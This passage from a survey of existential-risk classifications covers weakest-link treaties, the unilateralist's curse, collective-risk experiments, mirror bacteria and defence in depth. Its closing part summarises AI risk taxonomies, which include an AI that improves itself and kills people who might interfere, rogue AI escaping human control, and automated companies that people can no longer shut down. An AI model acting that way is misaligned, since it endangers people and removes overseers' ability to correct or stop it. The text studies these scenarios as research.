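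The campaign nearly failed anyway. Donations only trickled in, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett thinks this was less because of free-riding than because governments didn't understand how much they would save.

A country that eliminates smallpox while its neighbours still have it must keep guarding against it, but once the last infected country succeeds, everyone can stop vaccinating. Each country therefore had a good reason to finish the job if the others did, and the main obstacle was that some couldn't afford to. Such weak links need help rather than threats. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) notes that weak links give every country a reason to care about the stability of all the others, because a failed state can ruin the whole effort.

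Preventing bioterrorism is also a weakest-link problem, but the incentives are worse. A germ released in one country endangers every country, so each government gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own precautions and can't count on its neighbours to take theirs. Barrett expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Routine smallpox vaccination ended after the disease was eradicated, which left people more vulnerable to a deliberate release, and several countries have since paid for vaccine stockpiles.

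### When efforts add up

Greenhouse gases do the same harm wherever they come from. A climate treaty achieves little without the large emitters, but a small country like Monaco could ignore it with no noticeable effect on temperature. Each large emitter would like the others to make the cuts, and if only some of them do, polluting industries can move to the countries that don't.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 overcame this problem for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. American officials estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits worth 170 times its costs, and that making the same cuts alone would still bring benefits worth 65 times the costs. The United States therefore had a strong reason to make the cuts even if other countries did not. To bring in the others, the treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. From 1990, rich members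 also paid the extra costs that poor members faced in complying.

Trade restrictions work better as more countries join. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out but loses 0.2 in trade for every member. With 20 members it loses only 4, so it stays out. With more than 50 it is better off joining. The treaty therefore required a minimum number of ratifications before it took effect, which assured each country that enough others would join.

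Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which required only 38 rich countries to make cuts and gave the rest a strong incentive to free-ride. Anomaly replies that the treaties differed partly because the problems did. Ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes, whereas replacing fossil fuels would have cost far more, particularly for poor people. This seems right, and it means that even a well-designed treaty can't be expected to make up for costs of any size.

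Trade restrictions can also fail. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna has imposed them on countries that overfish, but it had only about 35 members when Barrett wrote, so the offenders could sell their fish elsewhere.

Negotiators can sometimes make a treaty easier to enforce by regulating something inspectors can see. From the 1920s, they tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers flushed into the sea, but nobody could check what a ship did in mid-ocean. In the 1970s, they instead required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks. Ports could easily check for the tanks and turn away ships without them, and Barrett reports perfect compliance. Similarly, a treaty on dangerous biology might work better if it regulated DNA synthesis machines rather than what researchers intend to do with the DNA.

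### When countries must hold back

A ban needs little money, but somebody has to notice when a country breaks it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when a nuclear power was fighting a country that had none. Grace, drawing on Barrett, partly credits a taboo for this, since any country that broke it would badly damage its reputation and might end the taboo for everyone.

The taboo on using nuclear weapons holds partly because nobody can hide a nuclear attack. Biological weapons are much easier to conceal, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing them, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. A taboo on using a weapon is therefore poor evidence that states would obey a ban on research.

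### Sorting existential risks

In Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*, Ben Harack sorts existential risks into three classes by the least cooperation needed to avert them. One country could save everyone from an asteroid. Many countries must work together to prevent runaway global warming or the loss of the ozone layer. Every country must help prevent a disaster from biological weapons research, because a single country that refuses endangers the rest. Harack suggests that artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology may all belong in this last class, and concludes that the world should start preparing now.

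Bostrom's narrower condition, that every country capable of developing the technology must cooperate, is more accurate than "every country", which is probably too strong. A country with no advanced laboratories doesn't have to give up anything, though it may have to stop foreign researchers from moving there. The number of capable countries changes over time.

The classes also fit protective measures better than they fit risks. For a pandemic, inventing a vaccine is a single best effort, reporting outbreaks is closer to a weakest link, and refraining from making the germ is mutual restraint. Grace likewise treats technical research on safe artificial intelligence as a single best effort and the agreement not to seize the benefits as mutual restraint. A government that classifies a whole risk as "weakest link" might overlook something useful it could do alone.

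Anomaly worries instead that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far. Barrett suggests that a worldwide ban on genetic enhancement could be a public good, but many people might not want such a ban. The idea of a public good is appealing because everyone can recognise the benefit whatever their moral views. This is true of preventing extinction, but not of preventing some of Bostrom's flawed realizations.

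### One defector

The earlier sums about self-copying robots and about attackers who evade the police share one formula. If *n* actors each have an independent probability *p* of releasing a dangerous technology in a given year, the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per actor | 10 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
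| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |

When the total risk is small, it is roughly *n* times *p*. If a technology becomes cheap enough for ten times as many laboratories to use, each laboratory's chance of causing a catastrophe must fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the total risk the same.

Asteroid defence needs only one country to succeed. If five countries each have an independent 70% chance of diverting an asteroid, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%. If all five had to succeed, as in eradicating a disease, the chance would be 0.7^5, or 17%.

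In practice, some countries are more dangerous than others. Suppose 99 careful countries each carry a 0.01% risk and one reckless country carries a 10% risk, for a total of about 10.9%. A treaty that eliminated the risk from all 99 careful countries would lower the total only to 10%, whereas making the reckless country as careful as the others would lower it to about 1%. Since the countries most willing to sign are often already careful, the number of signatures is a poor measure of a treaty's worth.

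They are also not fully independent. If ten laboratories rely on the same mistaken safety study, they will tend to err together. This makes it less likely than the formula implies that at least one will err, but more likely that several will.

### Mistakes by people who mean well

A disaster of this kind can happen even if no one is selfish or reckless. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the one with the highest estimate of the action's value decides for everyone, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. A mistaken preventive strike by the most alarmed government would be one example.

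In their model, each person estimates the action's true value, *V*, with a random error, and *F* gives the probability that this error falls below a given size. One agent correctly decides against a harmful action with probability *F*(−*V*), so the chance that at least one of *N* agents goes ahead is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

The formula for defectors also applies here, with honest error in place of bad intentions. The situation resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have brought in rabbits but hadn't. Austin's rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

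One remedy is for everyone to share what they know before anyone acts, unless the information is itself dangerous, for example if scientists disagreed about whether to publish a way of making HIV spread through the air. Someone who can't consult the others can instead be more cautious. In one version of the model, actions are as often good as bad, and both their true values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, the best rule is for each to act only if their estimate of an action's value exceeds 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to about 1.

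The extra caution prevents few beneficial actions. If the true value is −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that one of four agents causes the harm from about 50% to about 9%. If the true value is +1, at least one of the four will still act 94% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a majority vote partly because people are likely to accept one. Almost any rule that doesn't favour the most optimistic member would also avoid the unilateralist's curse, even one that lets the tallest person choose. If only those able to act may vote, the vote excludes anyone who thought the technology was a bad idea and never developed it. A vote on geoengineering among countries that already have the equipment would therefore be biased towards using it.

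The main objection is that many advances in history began with mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede the point, and the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses it against them. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. A simpler answer for existential risks is that people can usually try a good idea later if a majority wrongly rejects it, but nobody can reverse an extinction.

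### Games with a catastrophe at the end

Economists and biologists have tested in the laboratory whether groups can cooperate to prevent a shared disaster. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its rules. Each of six players received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it, depending on the version.

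If every player paid the fair share of €20, each kept €20. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50%, and €4 at 90%. Missing the target was therefore sensible at a 10% risk but not at 90%, where still only about half of the groups reached it. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, contributions rose with the risk, but most groups fell just short, so they gained nothing from the considerable amounts they had paid.

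Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows the threshold for danger. They put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In some groups, the students knew that they would each lose €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. In others, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked it after the students had bought their chips. Half of the groups of each type didn't know the exact size of the loss, but this made no significant difference. Before buying, every student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

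Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the catastrophe, compared with none of the 20 that didn't. The groups that knew it bought about 153 chips on average, while the others proposed higher targets but bought fewer than 80. Nearly everyone who knew the threshold kept their pledge, while about four in five of those who didn't know it broke theirs.

The prices explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the nine other players have bought 15 each, the last player can either spend €6 to reach it or keep the money and lose €15, so buying the chips is the better choice. If the threshold is unknown and the group has already bought 100 chips, one more chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the ordinary return adds €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole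 group. Nobody's contribution is decisive any more, so players free-ride again.

In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, a single student gave far less than promised. These were two students out of 200, or 1%, and at that rate the formula for defectors gives a group of ten a 9.6% chance of containing at least one such person. Any agreement that needs everyone's full contribution should therefore plan for some more effort than the target requires.

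### What the games mean for states

Most existential risks resemble the game with an unknown threshold. Nobody knows how large a nuclear war would have to be to end civilisation, or how widely a technology can spread before somebody misuses it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of the catastrophe won't be enough to make countries cooperate, and treaties need trade penalties or technical standards that make joining worthwhile for other reasons. Announcing a threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because governments would know that nothing terrible happens at exactly that point.

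Governments differ from students playing for a few euros in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. States negotiate for decades, employ experts and can punish each other, none of which this experiment allowed. But they also have very unequal interests, and voters may punish a leader who gives away more than other leaders do. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a version closer to real negotiations, in which 18 players were divided into six "countries" of three.

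*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could communicate, although real free riders ignored the communication. Milinski's team also tested delayed rewards for success. According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, people cooperated less when they had to wait a few weeks for the reward, and less still when the benefit went to future generations. This is a problem for preventing existential risk, because future generations have the most to gain from it.

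The experiments are more useful for comparing the groups than for estimating how likely a real treaty is to succeed. The students in both kinds of group came from the same university and faced much the same loss, so the uncertain threshold almost certainly caused the collapse in cooperation. Governments face that uncertainty too, whatever their other advantages.

### Mirror life

Scientists are now trying to practise mutual restraint before a dangerous technology exists. Many biological molecules can come in two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each component. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. They feared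 it could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try and that funders not support such work.

Acting early keeps *n* small. If five laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each had a 0.1% chance per year of releasing it, the yearly risk would be about 0.5%. With 500 such laboratories, it would be 39%. It also helps that researchers would give up little. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Ozone-destroying chemicals were easier to ban for a similar reason.

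In 1974, American biologists set an encouraging precedent by agreeing to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a way of lifting the unilateralist's curse. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year, where the scientists agreed on safety guidelines. But those scientists wanted to resume their work under better rules, whereas those who warn about mirror bacteria are asking people to give up a goal indefinitely unless new evidence shows that it is safe.

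Researchers discussed the issue further at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. Neither the meetings nor the recommendation could bind a government. A secret weapons programme would be the hardest case, as it was for the Biological Weapons Convention, though states would have limited interest in a weapon that might also kill their own people and crops.

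The scientists also have to decide at what stage to restrict the research. A ban on finished mirror bacteria would be clear, but it would apply only after most of the difficult work was done. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could make drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Banning it would leave a wider margin of safety but sacrifice some useful medicine, and no experiment can safely establish how wide the margin needs to be.

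## Classifying risks by how a disaster spreads and what fails

Several researchers classify catastrophes by what happens after they start. If a laboratory released a mirror bacterium, for example, the outcome would depend on how the bacterium spread, how soon anyone noticed it, and whether farms and hospitals could cope. Counting the laboratories that could release one helps to estimate the chance of a release, but is little help in predicting the outcome. The researchers' categories mostly don't require a view about which futures are worth having, so they avoid Cremer and Kemp's main complaint about classes such as permanent stagnation.

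### Three things that have to go wrong

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a catastrophe by the critical system it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failure of prevention or mitigation that let the disaster happen. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper's list ranges from the water cycle and the cells of the human body up to food supply and electricity.

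A large asteroid illustrates the scheme. People lack the technology to deflect it, which is the failure of mitigation. The impact raises dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for so long that the food system, a critical system, breaks down. Most victims would starve far from the crater. Nobody knows how to clear dust from the upper atmosphere, but people could prevent the global catastrophe by developing the technology to deflect the asteroid or by producing food without sunlight.

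A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could block sunlight too. These dangers have little in common as hazards, and different experts study them, but the same alternative foods could help after all three. Avin and colleagues therefore think these foods may deserve more attention than they get.

Suppose the chance per century of a famine caused by lost sunlight is 1% from nuclear war, 0.2% from volcanoes and 0.001% from asteroids. A perfect asteroid defence would remove 0.001 percentage points of risk. A food programme that prevented half of these famines would remove 0.6 points, or 600 times as much. But 0.5 of those 0.6 points come from nuclear war, so the programme would be nearly as valuable if it did nothing about volcanoes or asteroids. More generally, Avin and colleagues caution that a measure that helps with several risks isn't automatically a priority, because probability, effectiveness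 and cost also matter.

Looking at failures of prevention can also separate disasters that otherwise look identical. A pandemic might start because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory accidentally released a virus. The virus would cause the same illness and spread the same way in either case, but better monitoring of animals would not prevent the laboratory accident. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan also had an institutional cause, which studying the tsunami would not reveal. The authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it, which gave them a conflict of interest.

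### Vulnerability and exposure

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas borrow a formula from disaster studies:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

An earthquake is a hazard, buildings that collapse when the ground shakes are a vulnerability, and putting those buildings in an earthquake zone creates exposure. The kind of collapse described in "Governing Boring Apocalypses" needs no spectacular hazard, because a minor shock, or many of them, could bring down a civilisation that was already fragile.

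They sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as needing food and air.
- Passive ones exist because nobody has acted. The world has no refuges designed to survive a global catastrophe, for example.
- Active ones are side effects of things people do, such as growing the same few staple crops everywhere.
- Intentional ones serve a purpose. A country that keeps its nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning makes an accidental war more likely, but it does so to strengthen deterrence.

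The last three kinds of vulnerability correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, and they require different political responses. Governments can fix an omission by paying for something new, but they have to give up something they want to remove an intentional vulnerability.

Liu, Lauta and Maas list the lack of global coordination as a passive vulnerability. In their classification, a world whose governments cannot work together is more vulnerable to any hazard, including one nobody has thought of. Bostrom, by contrast, treats coordination mainly as a remedy for particular dangers, such as an arms race.

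People also knowingly accept exposure to hazards. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although it knew the city would remain unsafe. Residents of other disaster-prone cities, such as Tehran and San Francisco, stay for reasons of culture, history or livelihood. An international agreement to reduce vulnerability would often meet resistance for similar reasons, since many arrangements that make the world fragile benefit somebody.

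### Three chances to stop an extinction

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into an origin, a scaling phase and an endgame. Each stage has a matching defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive, and capable enough, for humanity to recover. The paper classifies each risk by how it would get past each of the three defences.

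| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered germ | Malicious | Cascading, as each victim infects others | Vector: people carry it everywhere |
| An asteroid blocks out the sun | Natural | Large from the start | Habitat: crops cannot grow |
| A false alarm leads to nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage: a few people can launch many weapons | Habitat |
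| A proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability: survivors cannot cope with a later disaster |
| An AI system unexpectedly improves itself and kills people who might interfere with it | Unseen | Leverage | Agency: something deliberately tries to reach everyone |

The two nuclear wars use the same weapons but call for different precautions. More reliable warning systems would help prevent the accidental war, while diplomacy would do more to prevent the proxy war. Stored food would help survivors of a nuclear winter, but it would not preserve the knowledge that later generations would need to rebuild power stations.

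The chance that a risk causes extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. If *c* is 10%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 10%, then *p* is 0.5%. Halving any of the three halves the total, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise looking for the one that is easiest to halve, even if another could fall by more percentage points. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and very hard to reduce, so money should go to deflection and food instead.

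Suppose the first halving costs $2 billion for response, $4 billion for resilience and $8 billion for prevention, and each further halving of the same factor costs four times as much as the last. With $14 billion, a government could halve all three and cut *p* from 0.5% to about 0.06%. If it spent everything on response, it could afford only two halvings, and *p* would be about 0.13%. A government with just $2 billion should put it all into response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise recommend strengthening all three layers only when the budget is fairly large.

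### When the layers fail together

The formula works only if *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities, estimated assuming that the earlier layers have already failed. Multiplying the average failure rates of the three layers instead may badly underestimate the danger.

Suppose each of the three layers fails 20% of the time on average. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8% of the time. Now suppose the great powers are at peace 80% of the time and at war the other 20%, and each layer has a 5% chance of failing in peacetime and an 80% chance in wartime. The average is still 20%, but all three layers now fail together about 10% of the time. Once prevention has failed, the chance that response fails too is 65%, because most failures of prevention happen during war.

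A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the 10% only to about 8%, while lasting peace would lower it to about one in 8,000. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat regional wars and bad global governance as underlying risk factors, much as Ord does with great-power war.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to safety techniques for AI. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If there were even a 1% chance of a flaw that defeated all ten, the chance of all ten failing would be about a hundred million times higher.

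One disaster can also disable the precautions against another. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened after a terrorist attack at one airport forced planes to divert to another. The second airport became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway used for take-off, and two collided there. The layers can interfere with each other too. Travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the disease, but they might also slow research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their calculations, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants actual numbers from the formula.

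### How the world makes a shock larger

The 2026 paper *Resilience* separates two sources of systemic risk, which are shocks from outside a system, such as earthquakes, and a few failures inside it that set off many more. A framework that Arnscheidt and colleagues published in 2025, and that Sundaram and Mani summarise, covers both. Its four parts are hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk.

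Amplification is the process by which a hazard does far more harm than its direct impact. When a container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal in March 2021, the ship suffered little damage, but the blockage cost billions of dollars in lost trade. A latent risk stays dormant until the world enters a particular state. For example, temperatures would rise suddenly if something like a war or an economic collapse stopped the spraying used for geoengineering. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that all four parts arise largely within the global system. Even with an asteroid, which comes from outside, the number of deaths would depend on how people had organised their food supply.

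The connections that amplify large shocks often protect people from small ones. Imagine ten regions, each with an independent 10% chance of a failed harvest every year. If they don't trade, each goes hungry one year in ten, but all ten go hungry together only once in ten billion years. If they share their food and have enough to cover up to three failures, each region goes hungry in only about 1.3% of years, but all ten go hungry in those same years.

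Most people would rather live in the regions that trade, but when the trading system fails, nobody outside it is left to help, which makes recovery harder. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that global coordination has a similar downside, because it can increase the interdependence that lets failures spread. The ten regions could keep most of the benefit of trade and avoid most of the danger if each also stored some food of its own.

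### Food, warnings and spare capacity

*Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) describes two ways to make societies more resilient. One is to keep civilisation working during a disaster, with spare capacity in supply chains and stronger protection for key points such as ports and electrical transformers. The other is to help people survive locally if civilisation fails anyway, with food stockpiles and ways to grow food nearby.

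A simple model shows what states could gain by agreeing on such measures. Ten countries each need 10 units of food. After a bad year, five of them harvest 12 units each and the other five harvest 7. If the five with a surplus ban exports, the other five are each 30% short, which could cause famine. If all five sell their surplus, each importing country has 9 units and is only 10% short. A reserve of one unit per importing country would cover the rest.

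The food agreement doesn't have to include every exporter to be useful. If only three of the five keep selling, the shortage is 18%, and each exporter that joins feeds some more people. A partial ban on self-copying robots, by contrast, leaves everybody exposed to the next careless laboratory. Countries could also start building food reserves by themselves. A national reserve mostly feeds the country that paid for it, so free-riding is a weaker obstacle than it is with greenhouse gases. They do need to coordinate when they stock up, because if every government tries to fill its granaries after the disaster begins, prices will soar and the poorest countries will get nothing.

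Early warning helps most when harm grows exponentially. If infections double every five days, a country that detects an outbreak twenty days sooner has one-sixteenth as many cases when it begins to respond. Early warning depends on honest reporting, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that blaming people for creating risks can encourage them to hide what they know. A government that expects to lose trade and tourists if it reports an outbreak has a similar motive, so an agreement might need to promise help to countries that report outbreaks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also recommend making sure that a disaster can't disable the response to it. For example, nobody should store the plan for a power cut only on a computer.

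Few of these measures need a world authority or constant surveillance, so the danger of permanent tyranny counts against them much less than it does against Bostrom's Panopticon. (Whoever controlled an international granary during a famine would have considerable power, which is one reason to keep some reserves at home.)

Existing institutions aren't organised around such measures. Sundaram and Mani report that governments mostly deal with global catastrophic risks one hazard at a time and give less systematic attention to the vulnerabilities those hazards share.

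Stockpiles and trade can make up for only limited losses of food. If a nuclear winter halved every country's harvest, nobody would have a surplus to sell. Five such years would leave a shortfall equal to two and a half years of the world's normal food consumption, far more than a reserve meant for one bad harvest could cover. This is why Avin and colleagues are interested in food that doesn't depend on photosynthesis.

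### From collapse to extinction

These classifications are better at explaining how civilisation might collapse than how everyone might die. Sundaram and Mani describe a scenario by Tonn and Stiefel in which the sudden loss of the world's oil causes institutions to fail, and starvation and uncontrolled pandemics follow. The survivors live in scattered groups without modern technology, and natural disasters eventually kill them all.

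The last step, in which every surviving group dies out, is the hardest to believe. If twenty isolated groups each had an independent 95% chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be 36%. With a hundred groups, it would be 0.6%. Extinction becomes much more likely if something affects every group, such as a poisoned atmosphere, or hunts them down. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added the endgame to deal with this problem. This addition is the main advantage of their scheme over Avin's, which covers threats to a large part of the population.

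Baum and Barrett reply that collapse may matter nearly as much as extinction. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and they think his comparison assumes that the survivors would soon recover. If the survivors never recovered, the two losses could be similar in size.

Baum and Barrett also claim that resilience helps with every global catastrophe except the small share in which the initial disaster kills everyone. Their exceptions include accidents in physics experiments and a superintelligent AI that no human resistance could stop. But Ord attributes more than half of all existential risk this century to AI. If he is right, and stored food would be useless in most of those cases, resilience would not help with the larger part of the risk.

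These classifications mostly leave out dystopias. A world tyranny could last forever without damaging food production, electricity or any other system needed for survival. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they cover only extinction, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit for cascading failures, since people could gradually and permanently lose power to AI without any initial disaster.

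### Attackers who adapt

Unlike asteroids, terrorists can look for whatever a government has left undefended. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues that methods based on this formula may fail to direct resources to where they would reduce risk most. American agencies used such methods to set priorities against terrorism. The formula closely resembles the one that Liu, Lauta and Maas use.

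Suppose a terrorist group wants to order dangerous DNA, which it can buy in either of two countries. Each country's checks miss 40% of such orders. An international fund can pay for perfect checks in one country, or improve both countries' checks so that each misses 25%. The fund should improve both, because the group will order from the country with the weaker checks. Its chance of success would then be 25%, compared with 40% if only one country had perfect checks. If the fund's analysts treated the group's choice of country as a coin toss, they would wrongly prefer perfect checks in one country, because they would calculate the group's overall chance of success as 20%.

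This makes coordination more important against attackers than against natural hazards, since attackers may target any country that does not take part. It also makes maps of critical systems risky to publish, because a saboteur could use a list of the most important ports and transformers.

The process classifications account for hostile intent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give it a class at each end of their scheme and note that an attacker who wants to kill everyone can anticipate the survivors' plans. They add that restricting access to dangerous information may stop malicious groups whichever system they intended to attack. This can help where restriction is possible, but their formula still requires an estimate of how an attacker would respond to each new defence, which the classes don't provide.

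### Deciding what to do first

Almost any reform can claim to reduce some vulnerability. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* includes overfishing, population growth, distrust of governments and flaws in computer chips among its examples. A minister who read the whole list would learn of dozens of vulnerabilities, but not which to fix this year. Ord worries that people will use risk factors to justify whatever they already wanted to do, and this worry applies even more to vulnerabilities.

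Liu, Lauta and Maas accept that their approach makes it harder to formulate a response, and that reducing one vulnerability may create another. They answer that a shorter list of risks can give false comfort. If governments prevented nuclear war and pandemics but ignored everything else, civilisation might still succumb to social strife or ecosystem collapse a few decades later. They add that better institutions would bring benefits even if no catastrophe came. Those benefits are a reason to improve institutions, but they don't show how much existential risk the improvements would remove.

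Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' halving rule is clearer, but it only covers how to divide money between the defences against a given risk or group of risks. They leave open whether to spend the next dollar on a specific danger, a whole class of dangers or an underlying factor such as poor governance. Baum and Barrett would decide by comparing how much each measure lowers the probability of a global catastrophe with what it costs, which requires the estimates that are hardest to make.

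Their best reply is that some of those estimates matter less when a measure works against several risks at once. The food programme described earlier, for example, prevents half of all famines caused by lost sunlight. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of such a famine at 1% from nuclear war and 0.2% from volcanoes, and another reverses the two figures. They will disagree about whether to spend more on arms control or on monitoring volcanoes, but both will find that the food programme removes 0.6 percentage points of risk.

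## Classifications of risk from artificial intelligence and the calls for an international agreement

The general classifications mostly treat artificial intelligence as one hazard among several, although an AI disaster could be caused by a terrorist, a careless company, an arms race or the AI systems themselves. Ord attributes more than half of this century's existential risk to AI, and several researchers have classified the ways it could cause a disaster. Many of them conclude that governments should agree on limits, but stopping a terrorist would require quite different limits from stopping an arms race.

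### An economy that stops needing people

In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) tell a story about companies that buy software to help their managers and gradually let it replace them. Competitors that keep human staff can't match their prices, so nearly every company either automates completely or fails. Mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies come to trade mainly with each other, until they could operate without any people.

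For years, life improves. Goods get cheaper, and many laid-off workers receive enough severance pay to retire. But auditors can no longer follow what the companies do, and even the directors cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic necessities and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

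Nobody in this story, "The Production Web", intends harm, and no single company causes it. This matters because Critch and Russell classify risks by who is accountable. They ask up to five questions about the technology's creators and stop at the first "no".

| Question | Class if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly responsible for the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
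| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization (if yes, state weaponization) |

The Production Web and the "flash crash" of 2010, a much smaller real event, both stop at the first question. In the crash, trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and cut the value of American shares by over a trillion dollars in minutes. People later reversed the damage.

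The scheme covers every case because each step is a yes-or-no question. Critch and Russell point out that this alone proves little, since sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Some cases also fit in two categories. For example, Critch and Russell class a criminal altering an AI therapist to traumatise people as criminal weaponization. But the program's creators meant no harm, so the case could also fit under "bigger than expected", which includes the unexpected repurposing of a prototype. The choice of category affects who should act, because developers can guard their own products but only the police can pursue the criminal.

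### Races and other causes

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks by four causes: malicious use, AI races, organizational failures and rogue AI. To warn about malicious use, it describes researchers who changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the program had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The example of an organizational failure comes from OpenAI, where researchers tidying up code accidentally reversed the reward for a model meant to write uplifting text. Overnight, the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. A rogue AI is one that escapes human control, for instance because it pursues a badly specified goal to an extreme.

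Their story of an "Autonomous Economy" closely resembles the Production Web. They blame it on a competitive race that pushes companies and states to hand over control, although this is in nobody's interest. They compare the process to natural selection, which needs only differences between individuals, inheritance and unequal rates of spread. Suppose companies with human oversight grow by 5% a year and companies without it by 10%. If those without it start with a tenth of the economy, they will have more than half after fifty years, even if no company changes its policy on oversight.

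Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. The causes can combine. For example, a company in a race might skip safety tests and release a system it cannot control. Slowing the race would therefore also prevent some accidents and rogue systems.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes catastrophes by how the harm develops. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, perhaps by taking the world's resources to pursue a harmless-sounding goal such as making paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse permanently.

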